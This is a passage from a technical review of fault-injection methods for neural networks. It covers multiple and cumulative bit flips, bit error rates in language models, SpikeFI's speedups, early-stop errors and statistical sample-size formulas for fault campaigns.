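Experimenters who inject several faults together do so for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different pattern of flips:

| Reason | Where the flips belong | How many |
|---|---|---|
| One particle upsets several bits | Next to each other in memory | Two or a few |
| Separate faults accumulate until the next reload | Scattered at random | More as time passes |
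| The memory has a known bit error rate | Scattered at random | Depends on the rate and the size of the memory |
| Single-fault rounds would take too long | The same sites as in single-fault rounds | As many as the experimenter can still interpret |

The number of flips alone is a poor measure of the danger, because their placement also matters. Two random flips in ResNet-20's weights land in the same weight about once in 277,000 tries, so a campaign with scattered flips almost never tests a weight with two wrong bits. Placement matters even more with error-correcting memory, which can repair two flips in different words but not two in the same word.

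Some experimenters imitate the accumulation of faults by injecting them in rounds and keeping all the earlier faults in place. A single defective circuit can also produce many wrong values, though they all come from one fault. Esposito and colleagues imitated such values with random flips.

### Two flips in the same weight

Xie and colleagues left memory faults out of their experiments on language models because error-correcting memory repairs single bit flips. Huang and colleagues used single flips as their standard fault, since not every GPU protects all its memory and one flip is the smallest disturbance they can study. But they reasoned that flips that get past the protection are more likely to come in groups, so they also tested two flips at random positions in the same weight.

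The second flip more than doubled the Phi model's accuracy loss, from about 1.6 percentage points to 3.6, although they describe it as making accuracy slightly worse. These losses are relative to the model's fault-free average of 65.5%, calculated from their results for each task.

The harm should roughly double if nearly all of it comes from one bit position. One random flip in a 16-bit weight has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit, and two flips have a 2 in 16 chance. Coalson and colleagues, who also flipped two bits per weight in their video models, grouped the results of one model by the higher of the two positions. Performance fell by 46.3% on average when that was the top exponent bit and by at most 3.4% for any other position. Phi's loss is half a point more than an exact doubling, which may be chance, since Huang and colleagues give no margin of error.

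Double flips like these model faults in unprotected memory better than faults in protected memory. Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson (2021) point out in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Single and Multiple Bit-Flip Errors* that the usual error-correcting codes correct one flip in a word and detect two. A double flip in a protected word would therefore normally cause an error message instead of a wrong answer, and only three or more flips could get past the code unnoticed. A protected word also usually holds several 16-bit weights, so the flips could fall in different weights, a case that Huang and colleagues left for later work.

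### Are eight faults worse than eight separate chances?

Chai and colleagues injected between one and eight faults per run into the GPU instructions of six language models, which had 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They drew each fault independently and did 4,000 runs per model in total. They called a run abnormal if it crashed or if any output token differed from the golden run. The average share of abnormal runs rose from 21.7% with one fault to 85.6% with eight.

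This looks like a collapse, but simple probability predicts almost the same figure. Suppose each fault spoils a run with probability p, whatever the other faults do. A run with n faults is normal only if all n are harmless, so the abnormal rate is

A(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.217 and n = 8, the predicted rate is 85.9%, 0.3 percentage points above the observed rate. On this evidence, the faults hardly affect one another, and an experimenter could have predicted the eight-fault result from single-fault runs.

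An observed rate well above the prediction would suggest interaction, where faults that are harmless alone do damage together. For example, two small errors might add up to change a token. If the rate is well below the prediction, that would suggest masking, where one fault cancels or hides another's effect.

However, an average over six models can hide an interaction. Suppose p were 15% in three of the models and 28.4% in the other three, which again averages 21.7%. The formula would then predict 72.8% for the first group and 93.1% for the second, or 82.9% on average. The observed 85.6% would be 2.7 points above that, which would suggest some interaction. The models did differ in vulnerability, and the smallest Qwen model was the most fragile, so the test should be done for each model separately.

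A result for GPT2 on WikiText-2, a language-modelling task, allows a rough check of this kind. The share of correct runs fell from 68.6% to below 10% as the number of faults rose. If the first figure is for one fault and faults act independently, the expected share for eight faults is 0.686^8, or 4.9%. This is consistent with the reported drop, but "below 10%" is too vague to rule out a moderate interaction between faults.

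A precise check would need more runs. If Chai and colleagues divided the 4,000 runs evenly, each model had 500 runs at each number of faults. A single-fault rate of 21.7% would then have a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points, and the prediction for eight faults based on it would have a margin of about 5 points.

Injecting many faults also magnifies differences between models. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, GPT2-large was still correct in 36.4% of runs with eight faults, compared with 25.0% for Llama3.2-1B. If the faults are independent, these figures correspond to failure rates of 12% and 16% per fault, so a gap of 4 points with one fault grows to 11 points with eight.

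### Crashes use up the silent errors

As Chai and colleagues added faults, crashes increased quickly while silent data corruption grew slowly or levelled off. They suggest that many runs crash before they can produce a wrong answer. This can happen even if the faults are fully independent. If each fault causes a crash with probability d and a silent error with probability s, the rates for n faults are

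crash: 1 − (1 − d)^n

silent: (1 − d)^n − (1 − d − s)^n

The table uses an invented split of the 21.7%, with d = 18% and s = 3.7%:

| Faults per run | Crash | Silent error | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 3.7% | 78.3% |
| 2 | 32.8% | 5.9% | 61.3% |
| 4 | 54.8% | 7.6% | 37.6% |
| 8 | 79.6% | 6.3% | 14.1% |

The silent error rate falls as the number of faults rises from four to eight, even though the system gets steadily worse. Reporting only silent errors would make eight faults look safer than four.

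The same effect matters for the best-known defence of injecting only single flips. Sangchoolie and colleagues compared single and multiple flips in 27 million experiments on 15 ordinary programs. They injected up to 30 flips per run, either in the same register or up to 1,000 instructions apart. Only about 2% of the multiple-flip campaigns had a silent-corruption rate more than 5 percentage points above that of the matching single-flip campaign. In most of these, three flips or fewer were enough to produce the highest rate.

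This is good evidence that single flips usually give a fair estimate of silent corruption in ordinary programs. It doesn't show that 30 flips are no more harmful than one, because Sangchoolie and colleagues left crashes out of the comparison, and runs that crashed early never received their remaining flips. The result is also unlikely to apply to campaigns that edit a network's weights in software. Those faults almost never cause a crash, so crashes don't limit silent errors as the number of faults grows.

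### How many flips are in a bit error rate?

Instead of choosing a number of faults, many experimenters choose a bit error rate. The expected number of flips is the rate multiplied by the number of bits. In a given round the actual number varies, and for small rates the probability of exactly k flips is

P(k) = m^k · e^(−m) / k!

where m is the expected number. Applied to the two networks of Ruospo and colleagues, the formula gives:

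| | ResNet-20 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight bits | 8.6 million | 70.5 million |
| Expected flips at a rate of 10^(−7) | 0.86 | 7.1 |
| Rounds with no flip at 10^(−7) | 42% | 0.1% |
| Expected flips at a rate of 10^(−6) | 8.6 | 71 |

At a rate of 10^(−7), 42% of the rounds with ResNet-20 contain no fault and repeat the golden run, and another 36% contain exactly one flip. Although the campaign is meant to study multiple faults, only about 22% of its ResNet-20 rounds contain more than one, compared with nearly all of its MobileNetV2 rounds.

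Equal flip rates can make a large network look fragile just because it is large. Suppose that 3% of single flips are critical in both networks and that flips act independently. At a flip rate of 10^(−7), about 2.5% of ResNet-20's rounds would fail, compared with 19% of MobileNetV2's. This is a fair comparison of how often the networks would fail in the same type of memory. To compare how well they cope with a fault, the experimenter should inject the same number of flips into both.

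Fixed numbers of flips can also answer both questions with one set of experiments. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the failure rates with one flip, two flips and so on, the failure rate at any bit error rate is

F = P(1) · f₁ + P(2) · f₂ + P(3) · f₃ + …

For ResNet-20 at a fault rate of 10^(−7), the weights P(1) and P(2), for one and two flips, are 36% and 16%, and all higher numbers of flips together account for 6%. The experimenter doesn't need to run fault-free rounds, and can calculate the result for another rate without new injections if the campaign covers the numbers of flips likely at that rate.

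The fault rate also depends on which bits are counted. In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025) divide the number of injected faults by the total number of vulnerable bits in one pass through the network, including inputs, outputs and running sums as well as weights. Ten flips therefore give a lower rate than they would if only weight bits were counted.

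The accuracy of two image classifiers with 8-bit weights fell as the number of faults was gradually increased, until it reached 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes. At equal rates, faults in the 32-bit biases and running sums did more harm than faults in the 8-bit values. The 32-bit values rarely need their highest bits, so a flip there produces a number far outside the normal range. An overall rate that mixes 8-bit and 32-bit values therefore depends heavily on the proportion of each.

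Vinck and colleagues also trained the networks with faults, then measured how many faults they and ordinary networks could each take before losing 1% accuracy. MobileNetV2 trained this way withstood three times as many faults as the ordinary version, and a small digit classifier withstood over 50% more. They injected no faults into the 32-bit values in this comparison, assuming the hardware would protect them, so the gains don't apply to a chip without that protection.

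### From faulty reasoning to garbled text

In a large language model, even a tiny bit error rate means many flips. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped weight bits at rates from 10^(−12) to 10^(−4) and tested the models on competition mathematics and programming problems. They also collected typical rates for different kinds of memory. The last column below converts these rates into expected flips for a model with 7 billion weights, assuming 16 bits per weight:

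| Memory | Typical bit error rate | Expected flips |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory with error correction, in a data centre | 10^(−12) to 10^(−11) | 0.1 to 1 |
| On-chip memory at normal voltage | 10^(−10) to 10^(−8) | 11 to 1,100 |
| On-chip memory at reduced voltage | 10^(−8) to 10^(−7) | 1,100 to 11,000 |
| Systems exposed to radiation | 10^(−6) to 10^(−5) | 110,000 to 1.1 million |

The type of failure changed as the rate rose. At low rates, the models mostly wrote fluent answers with faulty logic. In mathematics, answers that switched language or broke off early appeared at intermediate rates, and at high rates the output became strings of meaningless tokens. In programming, the change was abrupt. Faulty logic dominated up to a rate of 10^(−9), and above that rate all corrupted answers were meaningless tokens.

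Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to the strict rules of program code, which leave no room for small errors. That would explain why more programs fail, but not why the output turns into nonsense. The number of dangerous flips may be a better explanation. At a rate of 10^(−10) per bit, a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has on average 0.7 flips in a top exponent bit, so about half of the fault patterns contain none. At 10^(−8), it has about 70. The mathematics and programming tests also used different models, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

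The results at the lowest rates come from very few faults. Wen and colleagues repeated each setting ten times, and at a rate of 10^(−12) a 7-billion-weight model would receive only about one flip across all ten trials. Most of the wrong answers at that rate must be ordinary mistakes, unless the researchers excluded problems that the fault-free model also got wrong.

Size also affects the comparisons between models and between parts of a model. Some of the larger models began to fail at lower flip rates than smaller ones, but at the same rate, the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder receives about five times as many flips as the 1.3-billion version. The feed-forward layers were among the most sensitive parts, but they also typically hold over 60% of the weights. To test whether a weight in these layers is more sensitive than one elsewhere, the experimenter would have to inject the same number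 of flips into each part.

A few deliberately chosen bit flips can do far more harm than the same number of random ones, so these random combinations don't show how bad the worst case can be.

### Bundling faults to save time

Sotiropoulos and colleagues injected many faults per run because a separate run for each signal of the Belle II trigger would have taken about 488 days. They flipped bits at random moments, on average once every 1.846 microseconds, which is the time the design takes to process one input. They injected 1,442,840 faults in about 38,000 runs.

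Runs on the full design received 56 faults on average, so the researchers could seldom tell which fault had caused a failure. All but one of these 5,908 runs failed. The researchers also injected faults into each of the four main parts separately, so that they could at least trace a failure to one part. They present the results as a comparison between the parts, not as failure rates for the real detector, where faults are several orders of magnitude rarer.

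They tested each part at two fault rates. In one campaign the rate was proportional to the part's share of the signals, as it would be under uniform radiation. In the other, every part received faults at the rate used for the full design. Dividing the average time to failure by the average time between faults gives the number of faults per failure:

| Part of the design | Faults per failure, proportional rate | Faults per failure, full rate |
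|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | 10 | 16 |
| Neural network | 24 | 25 |
| Postprocessing | 7 | 32 |
| Output link | 25 | 59 |

Injecting faults closer together raised the number needed to cause a failure, most of all in postprocessing, where the full rate was 35 times the proportional one. The two columns would be the same if faults acted independently and the simulation detected every failure immediately, and the number would fall if faults made one another worse. The most likely reason for the rise is that more faults arrive between the one that causes the failure and the moment the failure becomes visible, and these are counted as if the design had survived them.

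The delay also depends on where the experimenter looks for failures. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues relied on the design's existing checks, the full design appeared to survive for 110 microseconds, or about 60 faults. Monitoring the connections between its parts reduced this apparent survival time to 44 microseconds, or about 24 faults.

Crowding may even have changed which part looks most fragile. In the full-rate campaign, which was meant to show how sensitive each part is to a single fault, postprocessing looked sturdier than preprocessing and the neural network. At the proportional rate, however, postprocessing needed the fewest faults to fail. The researchers still have good reason to protect the other two parts first, because postprocessing contains less than 3% of the signals and would seldom be hit.

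Bundling loses much less information when harmful faults are rare. If one fault in 1,000 is harmful and they act independently, about 90% of runs with 100 faults will pass, and each pass shows that all 100 are harmless unless two of them cancelled out. When a run fails, the experimenter can find the harmful fault by repeatedly splitting the set in half and running each half again. In the Belle II design, about one fault in 24 was harmful, so a run with 56 faults was very likely to fail. With ten faults per run, about two thirds of the runs would have passed.

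## How should successive rounds and sweeps over positions be organised?

In independent rounds, the experimenter restores the original network after each round, so each result reflects only that round's faults. This suits questions about particular faults, such as which neurons matter most. In cumulative rounds, each round keeps all the earlier faults and adds more, which suits questions about time, such as how long a satellite can run before it has to reload its weights. Ma and Bloom interpret the fault intensity in their tests as corruption accumulated since the last reload.

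The network still needs to be restored between rounds when the faults are cumulative. SpikeFI, the tool by Spyrou and colleagues, removes all the faults after each round and then injects the larger set. Raising the number of faults doesn't by itself make a series cumulative. PyTorchALFI, the tool by Gräfe and colleagues, generates a completely new set when the user changes the number of faults per image, so a round with 20 faults may contain none of the ten from the round before.

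Bit error rates have the same problem. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) represents the flips as a mask with one entry per bit, each equal to 1 with a probability given by the error rate. The experimenter can avoid the problem by giving every bit a fixed random number between 0 and 1 and flipping the bit whenever its number is below the error rate. A higher rate then keeps all the earlier flips and adds new ones.

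### When a fault stays behind

Suppose a campaign has 1,000 single-fault rounds and 3% of the faults are critical. Restoration fails once, after a critical fault in round 200, so the remaining 800 rounds also contain that fault. The campaign then reports about 81% critical faults instead of 3%. Most people would notice an error this large. A leftover fault that is harmless on its own is harder to spot, because it only turns every later round into a test of two faults.

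Restoration can fail in several ways. SpikeFI's bit-flip formula rounds the weight to a whole number of steps before flipping the bit, so flipping the same bit again gives the rounded weight, not the original. The tool therefore puts back the original value after the faulty layer has run. The saved value has to be a real copy, because giving the weights a second name in PyTorch doesn't copy them, and the backup changes when they do. Hooks can also stay attached, and corrupted values can survive in anything the network carries over between inputs, such as a language model's cache.

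*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) studies software bugs, but its checks work just as well for hardware faults. The program copies the original weights, injects the fault, and confirms that only the intended weights changed and that they changed by the intended amount, to within one part in a million. For faults injected through hooks, it confirms that the hooks are attached only in the right places and that the original function is restored afterwards.

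The experimenter should also repeat the golden run, for example after every 100 rounds, and compare its outputs with those of the first one value by value. Comparing only the accuracy could miss a leftover fault that doesn't affect it. If the outputs differ, only the last 100 rounds are suspect. Some GPU programs give slightly different results each time because they add numbers in a different order, so it helps to do two golden runs at the start to measure this normal variation.

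The repeated golden run has to run every layer. To save time, many tools skip the layers before the fault and use stored results instead. A fault left behind in layer 1 then has no effect on rounds that start at layer 3, and a golden run that used the stored results would miss it too.

### One cumulative curve follows one sequence of faults

The points on a cumulative curve are not independent measurements. Suppose each new fault lowers accuracy by a random amount with a standard deviation of s, regardless of the other faults. The total loss after k faults then has a standard deviation of s · √k, and the correlation between the losses after j faults and after k faults is

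r = √(j / k), for j < k

The correlation r between the results at 90 and 100 faults is 0.95. The curve looks smooth because neighbouring points share most of their faults, and one unusually damaging fault near the start lowers every later point.

A single sequence of faults can be misleading, as in the digit-recognition network of Spyrou and colleagues. If 100 random neurons die, the chance that they include at least one of the ten output neurons is about 14%. If the other dead neurons did no harm, accuracy would fall by 1.5 points on average, but most sequences would cause no loss and most of the rest would cause a loss of 10 points. Even ten sequences would have a 21% chance of causing no loss, and the network's training curves with accumulated faults came from only one sequence.

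Each sequence needs its own random faults. If the experimenter only shuffles one list of 100 faults, every sequence ends with the same 100 faults and, in inference experiments, the same accuracy. The spread in accuracy across sequences then shrinks to zero at the last point, where it should be largest.

Cumulative rounds are better than independent ones for measuring the effect of additional faults. In the simple model above, the difference in accuracy between 90 and 100 faults has a standard deviation of s · √10 if the faults are cumulative, because both measurements share the first 90 faults and their effects cancel out. With independent sets it is s · √190, more than four times as large. For the same reason, an experimenter comparing two versions of a network should use the same fault sequences for both.

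Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, studied accumulated faults in a chip that runs a small digit-recognition spiking network. They measured the bit-flip rate in a neutron beam, then simulated longer exposures at the same rate. About three flips an hour hit the part of the memory in use, so 840 simulated hours correspond to roughly 2,500 flips in 10,240 bits. They ran 45 independent simulations and reported the lowest, average and highest accuracy. The lowest and highest values depend on the number of runs, so percentiles would be easier to compare with other studies.

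The chip can also keep learning while it runs, which overwrites some of the damage, so not all faults accumulate with exposure. In the beam, two of the six long runs with learning suddenly lost much of their accuracy. An average over the six would have suggested a milder decline. Nijsink and colleagues suspect the losses came from faults outside the weight memory, which their simulations didn't include.

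### Adding faults until the first error

In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) end each cumulative series when a fault changes one of the network's outputs. They tested three small networks that classify satellite images, running on a microcontroller. Their tool flips one random bit in the weights of a chosen layer, runs the whole set of images and compares every output with the golden run. It keeps the earlier flips and adds another each time until an output differs, then records the combination of flips, reloads the weights and starts again. It repeats this for each layer until that layer has produced 100 errors.

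The results give a survival curve, the share of runs that still have no error after n flips. From the same data, the experimenter can calculate

h(n) = runs that fail at flip n / runs that survived the first n − 1 flips

If h(n) stays constant, the flips probably act independently. If it rises, earlier flips have made the network more fragile.

In a cumulative campaign, the first flip after each reload is a single-fault round, so h(1) estimates how likely a single fault is to be critical, though only roughly with so few runs. Guimarães and colleagues, however, say that a cumulative campaign can't show this probability, because a failure may come from a combination of faults. They therefore assume a probability of 50% when they calculate their margin of error. To find out whether a later failure needed the combination, the experimenter can inject the last flip alone into the restored network.

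Counting flips to failure can give an unfair comparison between networks that take up different amounts of memory. The microcontroller can store 4-bit weights either one to a byte, with half the bits unused, or two to a byte. Guimarães and colleagues found that the packed version failed after fewer flips and concluded that packing severely reduces reliability. But the unpacked version takes up twice as much memory, so flips hit it twice as often. If flips in the unused bits are harmless, the two versions would fail after about the same time.

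### Sweeping through a spiking network

A sweep visits positions systematically, usually with one fault per round. Spyrou and colleagues ran six such campaigns on two spiking networks, one for digits and one for hand gestures:

| Network and faults | Rounds | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, dead and saturated neurons | 6,518 × 2 = 13,036 | 45.6 hours |
| Digits, altered neuron settings | 94 × 90 = 8,460 | 9.0 hours |
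| Digits, connections | 840 × 11 = 9,240 | 4.3 hours |
| Gestures, dead and saturated neurons | 25,099 × 2 = 50,198 | 18.6 hours |
| Gestures, altered neuron settings | 523 × 90 = 47,070 | 5.0 hours |
| Gestures, connections | 5,632 × 11 = 61,952 | 1.3 hours |

The tool ran 189,956 rounds in total, which took about three and a half days. The 840 connections, called synapses in spiking networks, link 84 neurons in the last hidden layer to the ten output neurons. For each connection, the tool tried 11 variants: setting the weight to zero (a dead synapse), −10 or +10, and flipping each of its eight bits one at a time.

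In both networks, saturated neurons did far more harm than dead ones in the last hidden layer and the output layer. Unlike the digit network, the gesture network was also sensitive to faults in its first convolutional layer.

Changing a neuron's firing threshold, its response time to incoming pulses or its recovery time after firing had a noticeable effect only in the output layer. In the digit network, accuracy began to fall only when the threshold or the response time dropped to 40% of its normal value. The gesture network was affected by much smaller changes. In the worst case, it classified only one of its 11 gestures correctly, because the faulty neuron behaved like a saturated one.

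The connection sweep fits this pattern. Setting a weight to zero or −10 mattered for only a few connections, and most of the losses were small. At worst, such a fault silences one output neuron. Setting a weight to +10 did more damage because it can make the output neuron fire almost continuously, so the network chooses that neuron's class too often.

Flipping higher bits did more harm, but in the digit network even the lowest bit was critical for many connections. This is surprising because flipping the lowest bit should change a weight by only one of 256 steps, and removing the connection altogether rarely mattered. Spyrou and colleagues don't explain it. Perhaps the steps were large compared with typical weights, or even a tiny drop in accuracy counted as critical.

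### How SpikeFI saves time

With one image at a time and no layers skipped, 30 single-fault rounds on the digit network took about 33 minutes, or 66 seconds each. At that speed, the network's 30,736 rounds would have taken more than 23 days instead of about two and a half. Spyrou and colleagues measured the savings from several methods with dead neurons:

| Method | Running time saved |
|---|---|
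| Running all fault rounds on each batch of images before loading the next | Up to 27% |
| Starting at the first faulty layer | 26% for faults in the first layer, 86% in the last, 66% if spread evenly |
| Stopping when the output matches the golden run | 16% in the first layer, 3% in the third, none in the last two, 6% if spread evenly |
| Late start and early stop together | 70% |
| The same with batches of 11 images | About 85% |

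The order of the loops matters because moving images to the GPU takes time. If the program finishes one fault round before starting the next, it has to reload the whole test set for every round. Running every fault on each batch of images before loading the next batch is faster, but if the campaign stops halfway, every fault will have been tested on only half of the images.

Late start uses the layer outputs stored during the golden run. If the first fault is in layer 4, the results of layers 1 to 3 can't have changed, so the program reads them from memory. For a dead neuron, it can also skip recomputing the faulty layer, because it only has to set one stored output to zero. Late start therefore saves time even for dead neurons in the first layer.

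Early stop saves less time because it works only for harmless faults, and the comparison takes time. Larger batches help because a GPU processes several images together more efficiently. The fastest setting took 6.1 seconds per round, which is 91% less than 66 seconds, so the published percentages may use a different baseline.

Similar methods work for conventional networks. *SCI-FI* (Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2023) reduced simulation time by up to 70% with a delayed start and a mechanism called fault dropping, in tests on several families of image classifiers.

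Cumulative rounds benefit much less from late start and early stop. With ten faults, each equally likely to be in any of five layers, the chance that the first layer has no fault is only about 11%, so late start can rarely skip much. Early stop works only if the combined effect of all the faults has disappeared by the last faulty layer.

### Stopping too early

Early stop gives exact results if the faulty layer's output is identical to that of the golden run, because the remaining layers then receive the same input. SpikeFI can also stop when the total difference between the two outputs, summed over all neurons and time steps, is no larger than a tolerance ε. A missing spike counts as 1, and a spike that comes one step late counts as 2, since it is missing at one step and extra at the next.

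A single spike can change the prediction. Suppose the correct output neuron fires 21 times and the runner-up 20. If a missing spike in an early layer makes the correct neuron fire two fewer times, the network outputs the wrong digit. With ε = 1, the program would already have stopped and labelled the fault benign.

Spyrou and colleagues tested this by killing each neuron in the first layer in turn. At ε = 1, the program saved about 15% of the running time but had already begun to miss critical faults, and it missed more as ε grew. It had saved 16% in the earlier test with ε = 0, so the tolerance gained practically nothing. (The neuron sweep had found no critical faults in this layer, so the stopping test probably counts any changed prediction as critical.)

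These mistakes always make the network look safer than it is, because stopping a round early can label a critical fault benign but never a benign fault critical. An experimenter who needs a tolerance should run a random sample of the stopped rounds to the end and count how many predictions change.

### What one fault at a time can't show

A sweep of single faults can miss damage that requires two faults. Suppose an output neuron needs an input of at least 50 to fire and receives 60 from each of two hidden neurons. Either connection can fail on its own without any effect, so the sweep labels both faults benign. If both connections fail, the neuron does not fire. Even the exhaustive single-fault campaign on ResNet-20 could not find such pairs.

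Testing all combinations quickly becomes impractical. The 840 connections form

840 × 839 / 2 = 352,380

pairs. For one type of fault, at 1.67 seconds per round, they would take 6.8 days, about twice as long as all six of SpikeFI's campaigns together. With all 11 variants for each connection, the pairs would take more than two years. Triples of a single fault type would take about five years.

The experimenter can start with the pairs most likely to interact, such as connections that lead to the same output neuron. There are only 34,860 of these pairs, and testing them would take about 16 hours. This selection misses some interactions between faults that affect different output neurons. For example, one fault may weaken the correct class while another strengthens a wrong one.

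Faults that are close together in memory deserve particular attention. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) reports that 100 randomly placed flips reduced accuracy by 0.9% to 1.4%, and that 100 clustered flips did more harm. This is partly because sensitive bits tend to lie near one another, which a single-fault map could show. But clusters in other parts of the memory also did more damage than scattered flips, and a single-fault map would not have predicted that.

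Testing layers one at a time can be enough to choose which whole layers to protect. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) injected errors into each of the eight layers of VGGNet-11, an image classifier, and picked the three most fragile. It then compared this choice with all 56 ways of protecting three of the eight layers while the others received faults. The eight tests had identified the best combination. However, this is only one network, and the interactions between its layers may have been unusually weak.

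### Choosing between maps by layer, bit and unit

| Sweep | What it can guide | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| By layer | Which layers to duplicate, or to reload more often | Differences between the units within a layer |
| By bit position | Which bits to protect with error correction, and which number format to use | Where in the network the harmful flips are |
| By neuron or connection | Which units to triplicate, and which faults a factory test must detect | Combinations of faults |

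A map by unit is the most detailed, and the experimenter can average it to get a map by layer, but it takes by far the most computation. For large networks, a common compromise is to inject a random sample of faults into each layer or bit position. The experimenter then has to weight each layer's average by the layer's size when combining the averages.

A map is also specific to its fault model. In the digit network, dead and saturated neurons did the most harm near the output, while Guimarães and colleagues found that flipped weights did the most harm near the input. Both results can hold, because an early convolutional layer uses each weight many times, whereas a dead neuron there is only one of thousands. An engineer who used the map of dead neurons to guard against flipped weights could therefore protect the wrong end of the network.

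Maps by bit position can disagree as well. In the spiking networks the highest bits were the most critical, but in the microcontroller's networks most silent errors involved low-order bits. Guimarães and colleagues report that flips in the sign bit of 8-bit weights, and in the unused bits of unpacked weights, tended to crash the program rather than cause silent errors. A map of silent errors alone would make those bits look safe. Their log also lists every flip present at a failure, including harmless ones. The harmless flips are spread about evenly across bit positions, so they make the differences between bits look smaller but can't explain why low-order bits were involved most often.

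## How many faults must be injected, and how should they be sampled?

Testing every possible fault in a network is rarely practical, so most experimenters inject a random sample and estimate the share of critical faults from it. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, pointed out that researchers who tested circuits this way never stated how far their results could be trusted. The paper showed how to calculate the margin of error and work out in advance how many faults a campaign needs. Many studies of neural networks now use its formula.

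### Deriving the sample size

Suppose there are N possible faults and a share p of them are critical. The experimenter injects n different faults, chosen at random, and finds that a share p̂ of these are critical. Over many such samples, p̂ would vary around p with a standard deviation of

s = √( p(1 − p) / n × (N − n) / (N − 1) )

The factor (N − n) / (N − 1) falls to zero as n approaches N, because a sample that contains every fault has no sampling error. For large samples, p̂ follows a normal distribution closely enough that it lies within t standard deviations of p with a known probability. This probability is the confidence level, and t is 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%. The margin of error is therefore e = t · s. Squaring this and solving for n gives the formula:

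n = N / (1 + e² (N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

The experimenter chooses e and t and can count N, but doesn't know p before the campaign. The usual solution is to set p to 0.5, which maximizes p(1 − p), so the sample is always big enough.

For stuck-at faults in the weights of ResNet-20, N is 17,174,144. With a margin of 1% at 99% confidence, the calculation is

t² p(1 − p) = 2.58² × 0.25 = 1.6641

e² (N − 1) = 0.0001 × 17,174,143 ≈ 1,717.4

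n = 17,174,144 / (1 + 1,717.4 / 1.6641) ≈ 16,625

### Larger networks need hardly any more faults

As N grows, n levels off at t² p(1 − p) / e², which is 16,641 for these settings. MobileNetV2 has eight times as many possible faults as ResNet-20, but its sample needs only 14 more faults.

The same applies to transient faults. Ruospo and colleagues note that N, the number of possible faults, must then count every moment at which a fault can strike. If each fault in ResNet-20 could strike at 1,000 different moments, N would be about 17 billion, but the sample size n would rise only from 16,625 to 16,641. The experimenter still has to draw the moments with the right probabilities.

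Reducing the error margin e increases the required sample far more than enlarging the network does. Cutting e to a tenth multiplies the levelling-off value by 100, so a margin of 0.1% requires up to 1.7 million faults. At a margin of 0.01%, the levelling-off value is 166 million, which is more faults than ResNet-20 has. Corrected for the network's actual size, the formula gives 15.6 million, or 91% of all its faults.

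### Counting faults or counting predictions

Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues (2025), in *DEAR-CNN*, injected a sample of about 16,640 weight faults into each of several image classifiers and ran all 10,000 test images for each fault. They report the number of faults that changed at least one prediction, and also the share of all predictions that changed. Here are three of the networks they trained on CIFAR-10:

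| Network | Faults that changed at least one prediction | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5.0% | 2.46% |
| LeNet | 7.0% | 0.34% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.7% | 2.49% |

LeNet looks more fragile than ResNet18 in one column but seven times more robust in the other, evidently because many faults in LeNet affect only a few images each. The share of faults that change at least one prediction also depends on the size of the test set, since adding images can raise it but never lower it.

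The sample-size formula gives a large enough sample for both measures as long as the set of images is fixed. It assumes that each fault's score is either 0 or 1. If the score is instead the share of images the fault spoils, the scores vary no more than 0-or-1 scores would, so the margin of error is no wider.

At one millisecond per image, a campaign like this takes 1.9 days. To shorten it, Bellarmino and colleagues propose running only the images that are hardest for the network to classify. In their tests, these images revealed almost all the faults that were critical for at least one image, whereas random selection required nearly the whole test set to do the same. But testing only hard images would overestimate the share of predictions that faults change, because easier images withstand more faults.

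### Exhaustive campaigns as a check on sampling

The best test of a sampling method is to compare it with a campaign that covers every fault. Besides the 37-day campaign on ResNet-20, Ruospo and colleagues ran a 54-day one on MobileNetV2. They compared the results with four sampling schemes, each with a target margin of 1% at 99% confidence:

- The network-wise scheme applies the formula once, to all the faults in the network.
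- The layer-wise scheme applies it to each layer separately.
- The data-unaware scheme applies it to each bit position in each layer. ResNet-20 has 20 layers and 32 bit positions, which makes 640 separate samples.
- The data-aware scheme does the same, but replaces 0.5 with a smaller p for bits that matter less.

The data-aware scheme chooses p by calculating how much flipping each bit would change the weights on average, then converting this into a number between 0 and 0.5. With p = 0.01, a large population needs only 659 faults instead of 16,641. But this p is an informed guess, and if the true failure rate is closer to 0.5, the margin of error will be wider than planned.

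The margins in the table are averages over the layers:

| Scheme | Faults, ResNet-20 | Margin, ResNet-20 | Faults, MobileNetV2 | Margin, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network-wise | 16,625 | 1.57% | 16,639 | 3.28% |
| Layer-wise | 307,650 | 0.19% | 838,988 | 0.01% |
| Data-unaware | 4,885,760 | 0.06% | 14,894,400 | 0.001% |
| Data-aware | 207,837 | 0.08% | 778,951 | 0.008% |

The researchers recommend the data-aware scheme, which needs fewer faults than the layer-wise one and also shows which bits are critical.

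The last three margins for MobileNetV2 look far too small. The layer-wise scheme injects fewer than 17,000 faults per layer, but the same group later needed more than six million to estimate the failure rate of this network's largest layer to within 0.01 percentage points (Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*).

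The data-aware scheme injects more faults into sensitive bits than into harmless ones, so the experimenter has to weight each group's results by the group's size before combining them, just as when combining results from different stages of inference.

### A random sample works even if faults differ

Ruospo and colleagues argue that the formula applies only if every fault has the same probability of being critical, but that probability differs between layers and bits. They accept that a network-wise sample can describe the network as a whole, but not its individual layers or bits. They call network-wise sampling statistically invalid because its average error margin per layer exceeds 1%.

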